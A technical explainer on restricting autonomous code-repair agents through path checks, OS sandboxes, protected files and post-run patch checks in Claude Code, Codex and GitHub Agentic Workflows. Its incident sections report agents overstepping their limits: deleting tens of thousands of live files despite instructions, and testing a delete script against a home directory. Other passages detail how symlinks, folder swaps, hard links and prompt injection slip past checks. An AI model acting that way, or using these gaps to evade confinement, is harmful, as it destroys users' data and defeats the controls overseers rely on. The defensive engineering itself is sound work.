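# Limiting an autonomous code-repair agent: edit scope, secrets, minimal changes and a required verification pass

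## What a repair agent does and where its limits can be enforced

An autonomous repair agent is a language model that reads code, edits files and runs commands in a loop to fix a stated software fault. In practice, it works under four limits instead of having a person approve each step. It may edit only a stated part of the code, may not read secrets (credentials such as passwords, private keys and access tokens), may not add features, and may not finish until a named command succeeds.

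A repository is the folder that holds a project's files and the history of changes to them, which is usually kept by a program called Git. A patch is a set of changes to those files. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run parts of the project and compare the results with the expected ones. When a command ends, it returns a number called an exit code to whatever started it. Zero means success and anything else means failure, so a script can tell whether the tests passed without reading their output. Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of running the test suite automatically, on a separate machine, each time somebody submits a change. When a CI run fails, somebody has to find the cause and repair the code, a job people now give to agents.

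### The agent loop

A language model produces only text, so a second program, the harness, turns that text into edits and commands. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the whole software layer around the model, including its tools, sandboxes, permission boundaries and execution loops. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's task. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run. The harness carries out any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

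Suppose a test fails because a function returns the wrong month. The model first issues a tool call to run the tests. The harness runs them and adds the error output, which names the failing test, to the prompt. The model then issues calls to open src/date.js, change one line of it, and run the tests again. Once they pass, it writes a closing message, and control returns to the person or script that started the run. A real repair can take far longer. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, which is more than anyone wants to approve by hand.

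Every step in that sequence was a request. The model cannot touch the disk; the harness does that, and the harness can refuse.

The loop ends when the model writes a message without requesting another tool call. Bolin's example of such a message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". Nothing in the loop he describes checks that message against the files, so the loop ends the same way whether the model has fixed the fault or wrongly concluded that it has.

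### OpenAI's recipe of September 2025

OpenAI's *Use Codex CLI to automatically fix CI failures* (2025) describes a complete repair job that includes most of the limits in some form. It is a recipe for a JavaScript project on GitHub and consists mainly of one workflow file, which lists the steps that GitHub's CI machines carry out in order.

The workflow starts when the project's main CI run ends and continues only if that run failed. It fetches the version of the code that failed and installs the project's dependencies. Then it starts Codex with a four-sentence prompt that tells the model to read the repository, run the test suite, find the minimal change that would make all the tests pass, "implement only that change, and stop". The prompt also forbids refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) in unrelated files and asks for changes that are "small and surgical".

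Codex runs here in workspace-write mode. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can write only to the workspace, which means the current directory and temporary directories such as /tmp. They have no network access unless the operator turns it on, and a few folders inside the workspace stay read-only, including the one where Git keeps its history. By default, though, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the machine, according to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*.

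When Codex stops, the workflow, not the agent, runs the tests again in a separate step, so the agent's closing message has no influence on this step. If the test command returns a non-zero exit code, the job fails and the workflow skips its last step. If the command succeeds, the last step puts the changes on a new branch (a parallel line of the project's history) and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge them. A person reads the proposal and accepts or rejects it.

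OpenAI has since archived the recipe, with a warning about how it handles the API key and write permissions, and now points readers to a replacement. The order of its steps is still useful for understanding what each limit is for.

The edit scope, the set of files the agent may change, is meant to prevent damage elsewhere on the machine. Wiesen writes that Codex runs by default with the permissions of a real user. On a developer's laptop, those permissions allow it to delete other projects. The recipe's limit is loose because the workspace is the entire repository, including tests and build configuration.

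Limits on secrets are meant to stop leaks and misuse of credentials. A CI job tends to hold valuable credentials, such as the key that pays for the model and a token that can write to the repository. These are at risk even if the model never looks for them, because it runs other people's code. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* warns that build scripts, tests and libraries' installation scripts can all read a key that the operator has exposed to the whole job. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, a guide to running the agent on GitHub's machines, adds that read-only mode alone does not protect secrets. The recipe's prompt has no rule about secrets.

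The ban on new features and unrelated changes makes fixes easier to review. OpenAI's *Auto-fix CI failures with Codex*, a later guide adapted from the recipe, explains that small changes let a person quickly see whether a fix is safe to merge. If a one-line repair arrives inside several hundred lines of rearranged code, the reviewer either spends hours checking it or approves it without a careful check. The recipe sets this limit only in the prompt.

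Finally, the required command guards against false claims of success. This is the limit the recipe enforces most strictly. The recipe mentions the tests in the prompt, then runs them again in a step the model cannot skip.

### One rule in four places

The same recipe therefore enforces one limit with a written instruction, another with the operating system and a third with a step that runs after the agent has stopped. A single rule shows how much these methods differ. Suppose the operator wants the agent to edit only src/, which holds the program's own source code, and to leave the tests, the build configuration and the CI workflow alone.

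The easiest place to set a limit is the repair instructions, the written task the agent receives. "Edit only files under src/" takes seconds to write. Instructions can also express the widest range of limits, including ones that can't be translated into file paths, such as "do not add features". They save wasted effort even when a stronger control enforces the same limit. Bolin explains that Codex's harness inserts a description of the sandbox into the prompt, including the folders the agent may write to, so the model has this information before it tries something the sandbox blocks.

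But an instruction in a prompt can't block an action. Anthropic says that instructions in the prompt or in a project's standing instruction file "shape what Claude tries to do", while the harness alone determines what its coding agent, Claude Code, allows. The model may misread the rule or lose track of it during a long run. Text in a log or a source file may also contain instructions that conflict with the rule, a problem known as prompt injection. Another failure, probably a common one, occurs when the model requests a routine command to install a library and that command rewrites a file at the top of the repository. This breaks the rule even though the model didn't directly edit anything outside src/.

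The harness can enforce a rule in code by checking each of the model's requests before executing it. When the model requests an edit to config/app.json through the harness's own editing tool, the path is a separate field of the request, so the harness can check whether it is under src/ and reject the edit. This works whether the request came from a misunderstanding, a bad plan or an injected instruction.

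Shell commands are harder to limit because the harness has only a line of text, from which it is hard to tell what the command will do. The line "npm run build" contains no path, yet the build script it runs may write to a dozen directories. Anthropic's harness splits compound commands into their parts and applies its ordinary edit rules to any file that a command redirects output into. Still, Anthropic warns that a rule on command text matches the form in which Claude usually writes a command. The same program in another form does not match, so the rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Anthropic recommends a limit that does not depend on the command text.

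Many harness checks also end in a request for the user's approval, which matters more for a repair agent than for an assistant that someone is actively using. OpenAI distinguishes the sandbox, which defines what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. Nobody is there to answer during an unattended repair job, so the operator has to decide beforehand whether these requests will be approved or denied. If edits are limited to src/, a request to edit a file outside it has to be denied.

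The operating system can enforce the rule on commands regardless of their text. Wiesen defines a sandbox as a constrained execution environment in which the operating system launches a command with reduced permissions, and every process the command starts inherits them. If the build script tries to write to config/, the operating system refuses the write, even though the script ran three levels below the command the model asked for. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes how an operator sets such a boundary for Codex. A profile assigns "read", "write" or "deny" to paths, and a narrower path overrides a broader one, so the operator can express the rule by assigning "read" to the repository and "write" to src/.

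A limit may appear to be enforced at this level when it is not. Wiesen's team first tried to block network access on Windows by changing environment variables, the named settings a program receives when it starts, so that ordinary tools would send their traffic to a dead address. This caught a lot of normal traffic, but Wiesen called it "advisory" because a program could ignore the settings, much as it could a written instruction, and open a connection directly. The team ended up creating a separate Windows user for the agent's commands and blocking that user in the firewall.

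A real sandbox also has gaps, the most obvious being that it restricts only what runs inside it. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, while the built-in file tools run outside it and follow the harness's permission rules. Other processes that Claude Code launches, such as local tool servers, also run outside the sandbox, but with the user's full access. An operator who puts "edit only src/" only in the sandbox settings therefore hasn't restricted the built-in editing tool. The University of Vermont's guidance, updated in August 2026, makes the same distinction, with permission rules limiting the built-in tools and the kernel, the core of the operating system, limiting shell commands and their child processes. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox similarly applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from outside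 servers must enforce their own limits.

The sandbox may also be absent. Claude Code ships with it off, and if an operator turns it on but the machine cannot start it, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default. A separate setting makes Claude Code exit instead. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command whose policy the system cannot enforce. Refusing to run without enforcement is called failing closed, and it is the better behaviour for an unattended job.

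A sandbox can't restrict edits by their meaning. If the agent may write to src/date.js, the operating system allows both a one-line correction and a whole new calendar feature in that file. The sandbox's restrictions also don't apply to how a file is used after the run. OpenAI cautions that other tools or people may later run the agent's files outside the sandbox, and singles out scripts, build steps and package manager hooks. If src/ contains a script that developers run on their own machines, the agent can change what the script does there without leaving its edit scope.

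The last place to enforce limits is the finished patch, after the agent has stopped. Git can list every file that differs from the starting version, and a short script can reject the patch if any of those files is outside src/. This check works whichever tool, command or process made the change, so it is a good backstop for the other three places. For example, if the install command rewrote a file at the top of the repository, that file is on the list. Some checks only fit at this stage, such as counting the changed lines, running the tests against the complete result, or giving the patch to a reviewer.

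Such a script would fit naturally into OpenAI's replacement for the archived recipe, where one job lets the agent work and saves its changes as a patch file, and a second job applies the patch and opens the pull request. As published, the second job runs whenever the patch file is not empty. It does not check paths, and the instruction to rerun the tests is now only in the prompt. The older recipe was stricter because it had a test step, but that step ran on the same machine and in the same directory the agent had just used. OpenAI now advises running Codex as the last step of a job so that later steps do not inherit unexpected changes. A check on the patch is more trustworthy when it starts from a clean copy of the repository.

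A check on the finished patch covers only what the patch contains. It misses files the agent deleted elsewhere on the machine and changes to files that Git is configured to ignore. It also runs only after the agent has finished. That is often good enough for the src/ rule, because an operator can discard a bad patch, and most other damage disappears when a single-job CI machine is deleted. It isn't enough to protect credentials, because a test script could send one to an outside server during the run and the patch could still be a one-line fix inside src/.

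## Restricting edits to one directory

To restrict edits to src/, the harness must check that the path in each edit request is inside that directory. Comparing the paths as text is not enough, because different paths can lead to the same file.

### Checking a path

In a path, ".." means "the folder above", so src/../config/app.json leads out of src/ even though it begins with that name. A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that redirects whatever opens it to another location, which can be anywhere on the machine. The harness therefore has to resolve the path first, which means working out where the operating system would end up after following every ".." and every link. Only then can it compare the result with the allowed folder:

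```
may_edit(request, allowed):
    root   = resolve(allowed)
    target = resolve(request)
    return target == root
        or target starts with root + "/"
```

Suppose the repository is in /work/shop, the operator allows src, and src/shared is a symbolic link to /work/common. The function then gives these answers:

| Requested path | Resolved path | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| src/date.js | /work/shop/src/date.js | allow |
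| src/../config/app.json | /work/shop/config/app.json | refuse |
| src/shared/money.js | /work/common/money.js | refuse |
| src-old/date.js | /work/shop/src-old/date.js | refuse |

The slash in the function's last line prevents edits to files in src-old. Without it, the function would check only whether the target path begins with "/work/shop/src", so it would also allow edits to "/work/shop/src-old/date.js". People give backup folders names like this, so a plain prefix test can let the agent change a backup.

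The harness also has to resolve links and ".." in the order they appear. If it simplifies the path as text first, src/shared/../money.js becomes src/money.js, which looks safe. But the operating system follows the link at src/shared before going up a directory, so it opens /work/money.js.

A file that doesn't exist yet has no location to resolve. The confinement system for coding agents in *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) therefore resolves the part of the path that exists, appends the rest as written, and refuses any ".." in the appended part.

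*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) gives pseudocode for a simpler check named validateWritePath. It removes the repository's own location from the path, collapses "." and "..", rejects the request if any ".." remains, and then requires the path to start with one of the entries on the agent's list. The entry "src" would therefore also admit src-old/ unless it were written with a trailing slash. The pseudocode doesn't follow symbolic links, so src/shared/money.js would pass even if src/shared linked to a directory outside src/, although the real code may be stricter.

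The function also skips any agent outside the "scribe" tier, which is meant for agents that write documentation and similar files. A repair agent needs a shell to run tests, and scribes don't have one. It would need to be in Madatha's tier for coding agents, which has a shell, so the function would not check its edits. The remaining safeguards are a blocklist of commands and paths known from past attacks and a later comparison of the changed files with those the agent declared. Madatha describes that comparison as detection, not enforcement before the edit.

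Leaving these agents out makes some sense. A path check on the editing tool can confine an agent that has no other way to write files, but an agent with a shell can change files without using that tool.

### Write limits for shell commands

A command's text doesn't reliably show what it will write, as in the earlier example of a build script. Commey describes a case in which an approved Git command for viewing past changes overwrote the repository's Git configuration, using an option that sends its output to a file.

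A sandbox's limit holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests", according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

On Linux, both Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap, a program that gives a command its own view of the file system. That view is built from mounts, each of which attaches storage at a particular path and can be read-only. According to *linux sandbox*, a README in a mirror of Codex's code, Codex mounts the entire file system read-only, then mounts the writable folders on top, and then makes protected folders inside them read-only again. Where rules overlap, the one for the more specific path applies, so a read-only repository can contain a writable src/.

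This means the harness doesn't have to resolve paths. The kernel resolves the path when it opens the file, then applies the rule for the file's actual location. If src/shared is a symlink to /work/common, which is outside the allowed directory, a command that tries to write through the link gets an error, whichever form of the path it uses.

On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, a part of the operating system that checks a process's file operations against a list of rules. Commey notes that Seatbelt also compares resolved paths, so a symbolic link does not bypass a rule. Apple has deprecated the command that applies these rules, which usually means developers should stop relying on it, but deployed agents still use it.

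On both systems, child processes inherit the limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives Git, package managers and test runners as examples. But a command can also hand work to a program already running outside the sandbox. For example, Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, has a command-line tool that sends requests to a background service with wide powers over the machine. Anthropic warns that letting sandboxed commands contact this service effectively gives them access to the host.

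A tight limit also blocks some writes that the repair needs. If only src/ is writable, a test run that saves its report at the top of the repository will fail. When a tool must write elsewhere, Anthropic recommends granting access to the specific extra path instead of exempting the tool from the sandbox. A repair job can do the same by giving test output its own writable folder and leaving the rest of the repository read-only.

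### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Both companies present the sandbox partly as a way to interrupt the user less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure measures convenience and doesn't show how many harmful writes the sandbox stopped.

The products start from different defaults, which the companies' documentation from May to November 2026 describes as follows:

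| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | Off | On |
| Where sandboxed commands may write | The working directory and everything below it | The working directory and temporary folders; Codex recommends read-only mode if the folder is not under version control |
| Built-in file editing | Outside the sandbox, under permission rules | Within the same limits as commands |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | A separate Windows sandbox |
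| If the sandbox cannot start | Runs commands without it, unless the operator changes a setting | Refuses policies it cannot enforce |

Neither default restricts edits to src/. To do that in Codex, the operator needs the permission profile described earlier, with "read" for the repository and "write" for src/. Some machines can't enforce that combination. OpenAI says the weaker of Codex's two Windows sandboxes does not support every mixture of readable and writable folders, and that on restricted container hosts the Linux version can fall back to methods with similar gaps. In these cases Codex refuses the policy, so the operator finds out before the agent edits anything.

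In Claude Code, a permission rule that denies edits to config/ applies to both the editing tool and commands run in the sandbox, because Claude Code merges the paths in its permission rules into the sandbox's configuration. However, a path with a single leading slash refers to different folders in permission rules and sandbox settings, so an operator who copies one across unchanged protects, or opens, the wrong folder. In the sandbox settings, /tmp/build is an absolute path, but Anthropic explains that a single leading slash in a permission rule means a path inside the project.

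Claude Code's command sandbox does not cover its file tools, local tool servers or hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set points, such as before a tool call. Anthropic therefore says the sandbox is not sufficient by itself for fully unattended runs. Its separate sandbox runtime, still a research preview, places the whole Claude Code process behind the same kind of boundary. Containers and virtual machines can also isolate the whole process. In a container, mounting src/ as writable and the rest of the repository as read-only would restrict every tool's edits to src/.

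Codex's sandbox covers more by default. OpenAI says it applies to spawned commands, "not just to Codex's built-in file operations". The exceptions include outside tool servers, app connectors, browser control and any action approved to run outside the sandbox. An operator who adds a tool server to a repair job has to check separately what that server can write to.

### When the sandbox cannot start

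A sandbox depends on features of the machine that may be missing. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs bubblewrap and a second program that relays network traffic. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy prevents bubblewrap from creating the isolated environment it needs. Bubblewrap also fails to start inside an unprivileged container unless the operator turns on a mode that Anthropic says considerably weakens security. CI jobs often run in containers, so a sandbox that works on a developer's laptop may be unavailable when the agent runs unattended in CI.

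Claude Code's default of running the commands anyway is called failing open. It makes some sense for a developer at a keyboard, who sees a warning and can stop. An unattended repair job needs different settings, which Anthropic gives for organizations that require the sandbox:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

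The failIfUnavailable setting makes Claude Code fail closed if the sandbox is unavailable. When the sandbox works and blocks a command, Claude may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, subject to the user's approval. Setting allowUnsandboxedCommands to false makes the harness ignore these requests. Commands that the operator has explicitly exempted still run outside the sandbox, so the list of exemptions should be short or empty.

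If bubblewrap is not installed, Codex falls back on a bundled helper. The helper needs permission to create the isolated view, and Codex displays a warning at startup if that permission is missing. For containers that block the sandbox altogether, OpenAI advises configuring the container to provide the isolation and then running Codex with its own sandbox off. The container is then the only boundary, so if the operator has mounted the entire repository as writable, the agent can edit all of it.

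Anthropic's sandbox runtime won't start if its settings file is invalid. If the default file doesn't exist, however, it starts anyway and limits writes to a few built-in folders. Anthropic cautions, "Don't take a clean start as proof your settings loaded." Here, a missing file causes only a failed run, because the agent can't write even to src/.

A simple test catches most of these problems. Before the agent starts, the job can try to create an empty file outside src/ from inside the same sandbox, and stop if the file appears. Codex has a subcommand that runs any command under its sandbox. The test should never try to delete anything, as one developer learned in August 2026.

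### When a path stops meaning the same thing

A correct path check can still fail to prevent an edit outside the allowed directory, because the path's target can change between the check and the write. Suppose the harness resolves src/data/out.json, finds that it lies inside src/, and approves the edit. Before the harness opens the file, a program left running by an earlier command replaces the folder src/data with a link to a folder outside src/. The harness then writes to the approved path, which now leads to a file outside src/.

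Commey reports that six coding assistants followed a link in the project and wrote to a file in the user's home directory. Their approval dialogs showed the name of the link, so users could not tell from the dialog which file they were letting the assistant change.

Commey proposes object-bound confinement, which means authorizing a specific object and then acting only on that object. The agent's process cannot open files in the repository, so it sends each request to a separate program, the broker, which decides whether to allow the request and performs the action. The broker resolves the path and records the file's inode number, which identifies the file regardless of its name. It then opens the repository's folder and follows the path one folder at a time, refusing any symbolic link on the way. For a read, it checks the inode number of the file it reaches against the recorded one. For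 a write, it creates a temporary file in the folder it has reached and moves that file into place, which replaces any link at the destination instead of following it.

The broker also forbids the programs it starts from creating further processes, so nothing stays behind to swap folders during a later request. Commey tested the folder swap ten times in each of four configurations. It succeeded every time when both the folder-by-folder walk and the ban on new processes were removed, and never when at least one was in place. Such flaws are evidently hard to avoid even for somebody looking for them. An earlier version of Commey's own system had this one, among eight that Commey found while building the attack suite and reviewing the code. Seven of the eight were mismatches between a name and an object.

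In a wider evaluation, Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against several configurations. With an allowlist of tools and commands, 66 succeeded, and adding a command sandbox modelled on those in deployed products reduced this to 56. Commey's system let two through, both of which sent an encoded or divided secret to a permitted network address, and held 14 for a person to review. These totals exaggerate the benefit for an operator who cares mainly about edit scope, because they include 11 attacks on approvals and the request protocol that all succeeded against the simpler configurations. Of the 15 file-system attacks, some of which were reads, 11 succeeded against the allowlist, seven succeeded with the sandbox added, and none succeeded against Commey's system, which held five for review.

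When Commey recreated the approval-dialog incident, the attack succeeded even with the command sandbox, which did not confine the agent's own process. Anthropic's advice on unattended runs is meant to close this gap. A write limit around the whole agent should also defeat the folder swap, because the kernel checks the location it reaches at the time of the write.

Such a limit doesn't prevent edits through hard links, which are additional names for a single file. If a file in config/ also has a name inside src/, the agent can change it through the permitted name, and resolving the path won't detect this. Commey's broker refuses to start any program while the repository contains a file with more than one name. This also blocks harmless cases, such as the hard links Git creates when someone clones a repository from another folder on the same disk.

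Commey's system is a prototype for macOS, and Commey designed both the defences and the attacks. It completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations but only four of seven longer workflows. Its ban on new processes would seriously hinder repair jobs, since many test runners start worker processes. It also holds some requests for review, and an autonomous agent would have nobody to review them. A whole-process sandbox or a container is more practical for now.

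### The deletions of summer 2026

Folder links can cause the same damage without an attacker. In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted tens of thousands of files from a live project. The post has since disappeared, so the evidence is press reports of one person's account.

According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked for repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. The agent's instructions were to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the files for testing. The old mirror contained 614 junctions (Windows folders that redirect to another location, much like symbolic links) that pointed back to the live files.

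TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* adds that the project's own script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a cleanup script. That script protected the junctions but not the folders nested below them. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, 7,332 from the old mirror and 48,218 that were live. The first article says more simply that the agent failed to recognise the junctions as pointers. Both say the script also destroyed Git's stored data. Git could still list thousands of filenames but could no longer recover their contents.

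The clear instruction to leave the originals alone did not prevent the deletions. A path check on the editing tool would not have prevented them either, because a script deleted the files. An operating-system write limit would have stopped the script if the mirror had been the only writable folder, since every deletion through a junction would have affected files outside it. But if the developer had started the agent in a folder that held both the mirror and the live files, the usual "working directory" limit would have allowed the agent to delete both.

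Claude Code has no sandbox for native Windows, so the developer would have needed a container, a virtual machine or WSL2 (the Linux environment that runs inside Windows). A container holding only a full copy of the project would probably have been simplest, because the live files would not have existed inside it. The agent could still have deleted files in the copy, since permission to write to a folder normally includes permission to delete its contents. Only a backup elsewhere protects files inside the edit scope.

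The August incident began as an attempt to make deletion safer. Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, for a script that would give each agent its own folder under /tmp and clean it up afterwards. Guillemot (2026) recounts in the thread archived as *Bad news* that the model began reviewing its design without being asked. The review triggered a safety classifier twice, which switched the work to an older model, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 noted that a symbolic link in /tmp could cause a cleanup to delete data elsewhere. It wrote a "safe" delete script that was supposed to work only inside /tmp and tested it by trying to delete the home directory.

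According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the script's check correctly identified the home directory as a dangerous target, but the test's cleanup step then reused the variable that held the directory's path. Guillemot stopped the deletion too late to prevent the loss, but he recovered most of the data from Git, session logs and other sources. Tom's Hardware thinks the switch to an older model likely contributed, which is plausible but a guess.

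Limiting writes to the project folder and /tmp would have stopped the faulty cleanup with an error, provided that the project folder was not the home directory itself. Checking the command's text is much weaker protection. Anthropic says Claude Code still prompts the user before running rm, the standard deletion command, on the home directory, even when it approves sandboxed commands automatically. But when a script stores the target in a variable, the path may not appear in the command that the harness checks.

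Codex users had lost files in a similar way a month earlier. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. The deletions happened most often in full-access mode, without the sandbox. The model would try to change HOME, the variable that stores the home directory's location, to set up a temporary folder, and then delete the real home directory by mistake. Codex's default write limit would have blocked that deletion for any project kept in its own folder. In a container, the same mistake would have deleted only the container's home directory and anything the operator had mounted there as writable.

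## Protecting sensitive files inside the allowed directory

Restricting the agent to one directory does not sufficiently protect some of the files inside it. After the run, a program outside the sandbox may execute those files or follow instructions in them.

Confining the agent to src/ keeps it away from most sensitive files. But the fault may lie in the build setup or a library version, so the operator may need a wider edit scope with exceptions for sensitive files. A protected file is one the agent may not change even though it is inside the edit scope.

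### Files that other programs run or obey

GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, runs whatever commands are in the workflow files in .github/workflows/. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that everything in an action shares one trust domain by default, so a command added to one step may reach a token intended for another. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* adds that anyone with write access to a repository can trigger its workflows unless an administrator restricts this. An agent with a developer's full access could therefore change a workflow and trigger it.

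Git hooks are scripts that Git runs at certain moments, such as just before a commit. Codex makes Git's own folder read-only, but many projects also keep hooks in an ordinary folder, such as .githooks/ or .husky/, to share them with the team. Once a developer has set up the project, Git runs these scripts with that developer's permissions.

Editors and coding agents also read configuration from the repository, in folders such as .vscode/, .cursor/ and .claude/. NVIDIA's AI Red Team warns in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that this configuration can include shell commands. The agent's harness may run these commands, often outside the sandbox, when a user submits a prompt or when the harness starts a local tool server. One altered hook setting can affect everyone who clones the repository. The same folders may hold the list of commands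 the agent is allowed to run, so an agent that can edit them can allow itself to run more.

Coding agents read instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, when they start and treat them as the project's standing instructions, even if the files contain nothing executable. If a prompt injection causes a repair agent to add one sentence to such a file, that sentence will influence later runs too.

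Dependency manifests are the hardest files to protect, because a repair agent often has a good reason to edit them, for example to update an old library that is causing the bug. A manifest such as package.json lists the outside libraries a project uses, and a lock file such as package-lock.json records their exact versions. The package manager downloads whatever these files list and may run the libraries' installation scripts, so one changed line can bring unknown code onto every developer's machine.

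### NVIDIA's rule for configuration files

To defend against prompt injection, NVIDIA's Red Team considers it mandatory to restrict network access, block writes outside the workspace, and block writes to configuration files "no matter where they are located".

NVIDIA's configuration rule is the strictest about approvals. NVIDIA lets users approve some other writes outside the workspace, but the tool must not ask them to approve a change to the agent's configuration. Users must make that change themselves. This fits NVIDIA's wider worry that people who see many approval requests start to accept them without reading.

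The rule interferes very little with repair jobs, since fixing a broken program rarely requires changing the agent's hooks. Its benefit is harder to judge because NVIDIA bases its advice on the Red Team's experience and gives no figures for how often such attacks occur or how many the rule stops. The detailed rule covers only agent configuration and extensions, so CI workflows and manifests need a separate rule.

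An operator can enforce all of this during the run by making the sensitive paths read-only inside a writable repository. GitHub's product adds a second check after the agent has stopped.

### Separating the proposal from its publication

GitHub (2026) released Agentic Workflows as a public preview in June 2026. The operator describes a job in a Markdown file, and a compiler turns that file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow that runs a coding agent. GitHub lists analyzing CI failures among its uses.

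The agent runs with read-only access to GitHub. It can edit files and commit changes in its own copy of the repository, but it can't publish them. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, a repair reaches the project in these steps:

1. The agent finishes its work and records a request for a pull request in a structured file.
2. The system exports the agent's commits as a patch covering everything since the original checkout.
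3. A separate job, which does have write permission, fetches the latest version of the target branch and applies the patch to a new branch.
4. That job pushes the new branch and opens the pull request.

GitHub's *Glossary* describes a separate job that scans the agent's output for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code before the publishing job runs.

The separation is meant to limit an attacker who takes control of the agent to making requests. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires the publishing side to validate each request before calling GitHub's API, and to reject invalid requests without side effects. The specification is a working draft that proposes ways to test its requirements, but it doesn't report how well the checks perform against real attacks.

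An operator can also give a workflow direct write permission, which GitHub treats as a separate trust boundary. The file rules below apply only to pull requests, so they wouldn't restrict an agent that pushes changes directly.

### The rules for files in a patch

Four settings determine which files can reach a pull request:

| Setting | What it does | What happens to a file or patch it catches |
|---|---|---|
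| excluded-files | Removes matching files from the patch | The rest of the patch continues without them |
| allowed-files | Requires every file in the patch to match a listed pattern | The job refuses the patch |
| protected-files | Checks the patch against a built-in list of sensitive files | Depends on the chosen policy |
| max-patch-files | Limits the number of files in the patch, to 100 by default | Creation of the pull request fails, with an error that gives the count |

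The system applies exclusions first, while generating the patch. Excluded files are no longer in the patch, so they skip the allowed-files and protected-files checks and don't count towards the maximum. The two checks then run independently, and the patch has to pass both, so listing package.json under allowed-files doesn't remove its protection.

The built-in list covers all the classes described above. It matches manifests and lock files by name anywhere in the repository, and folders such as .github/ and .husky/ by location. It includes the instruction files for whichever agent the workflow uses, as well as README.md and similar documents, because agents often read these as context. It also includes CODEOWNERS, which determines who must review a change. Finally, it protects any top-level folder whose name begins with a dot, so it covers a new tool's configuration folder without needing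 an update.

No list of protected files is complete. The version published in May 2026 omits test files, Cargo.toml, which is the manifest for Rust projects, and Makefiles, whose commands developers run on their own machines. An operator can close these gaps with allowed-files, which refuses every file the operator did not name.

The "blocked" policy makes publication fail if the agent has changed a protected file. GitHub then reports the files responsible and cancels the agent's remaining requests, such as a comment announcing the fix. The "fallback-to-issue" policy leaves the decision to a person, and "allowed" turns the protection off. GitHub's May 2026 documentation lists "blocked" as the default, but GitHub has since added a less strict policy called "request-review", so an operator who relies on publication failing should set "blocked" explicitly.

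### A worked example

Suppose an agent repairs the date fault in src/date.js. Along the way it reinstalls the libraries, which changes package-lock.json, and it edits the CI workflow to skip a slow step. The operator has set these rules and left the maximum at 100 files:

```
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    excluded-files:
      - "package-lock.json"
    allowed-files:
      - "src/**"
    protected-files: blocked
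```

In these patterns, two asterisks match files at any depth, so "src/**" covers everything under src/. The three files fare as follows:

| File | excluded-files | allowed-files | protected-files | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| src/date.js | No match | Match | Not protected | Acceptable |
| package-lock.json | Match | Not checked | Not checked | Removed from the patch |
| .github/workflows/ci.yml | No match | No match | Protected | Refused |

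The workflow file fails both checks, and one refused file stops the whole patch, including the correct change to src/date.js. Without the workflow edit, the job would have opened a pull request containing only src/date.js.

In the second outcome, the agent ran its tests with the new package-lock.json, but the reviewer would receive the repair without it. If the fix depends on a newer library version, it could work for the agent and fail for everyone else. Pull requests from Agentic Workflows don't trigger CI by default, so unless the operator has configured them to, nobody may notice until a developer tries the change. It is safest to exclude only files that the repair can't need, such as build output that the project regenerates.

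The patterns are also easy to get wrong. GitHub's own example for excluding lock files, `**/*.lock`, matches `yarn.lock` but not `package-lock.json`. A worse mistake is to confuse `excluded-files` with the `exclude` option of `protected-files`, which has nearly the opposite effect. Listing `package-lock.json` under `excluded-files` discards the agent's changes to it, whereas listing it under `exclude` removes its protection, so the changes can go into the pull request.

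### Stopping the write or rejecting the patch

If ci.yml had been read-only during the run, the agent would have received an error when it tried to edit the file. It could then have left the slow step alone and submitted the good fix. The patch check runs too late for the agent to correct the mistake.

Blocking the write also protects the rest of the run. If the agent changes a hook and then commits, Git may execute the new hook before anyone looks at the patch.

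But a write limit applies to each write separately, so it can't check a new library version against the code that uses it. It also blocks harmless experiments. For example, an agent might temporarily install an older version of a library to find out when a fault appeared. A read-only manifest could prevent this, whereas a patch check would find nothing to reject if the agent undid the change before committing.

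Rejecting a patch can't undo anything that happened outside the repository, such as a leak during the tests. GitHub therefore runs the agent behind a firewall and keeps credentials out of its container. Similarly, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, making one request depend on another does not roll back an operation that has already succeeded, so a comment posted early stays up even if a later step fails.

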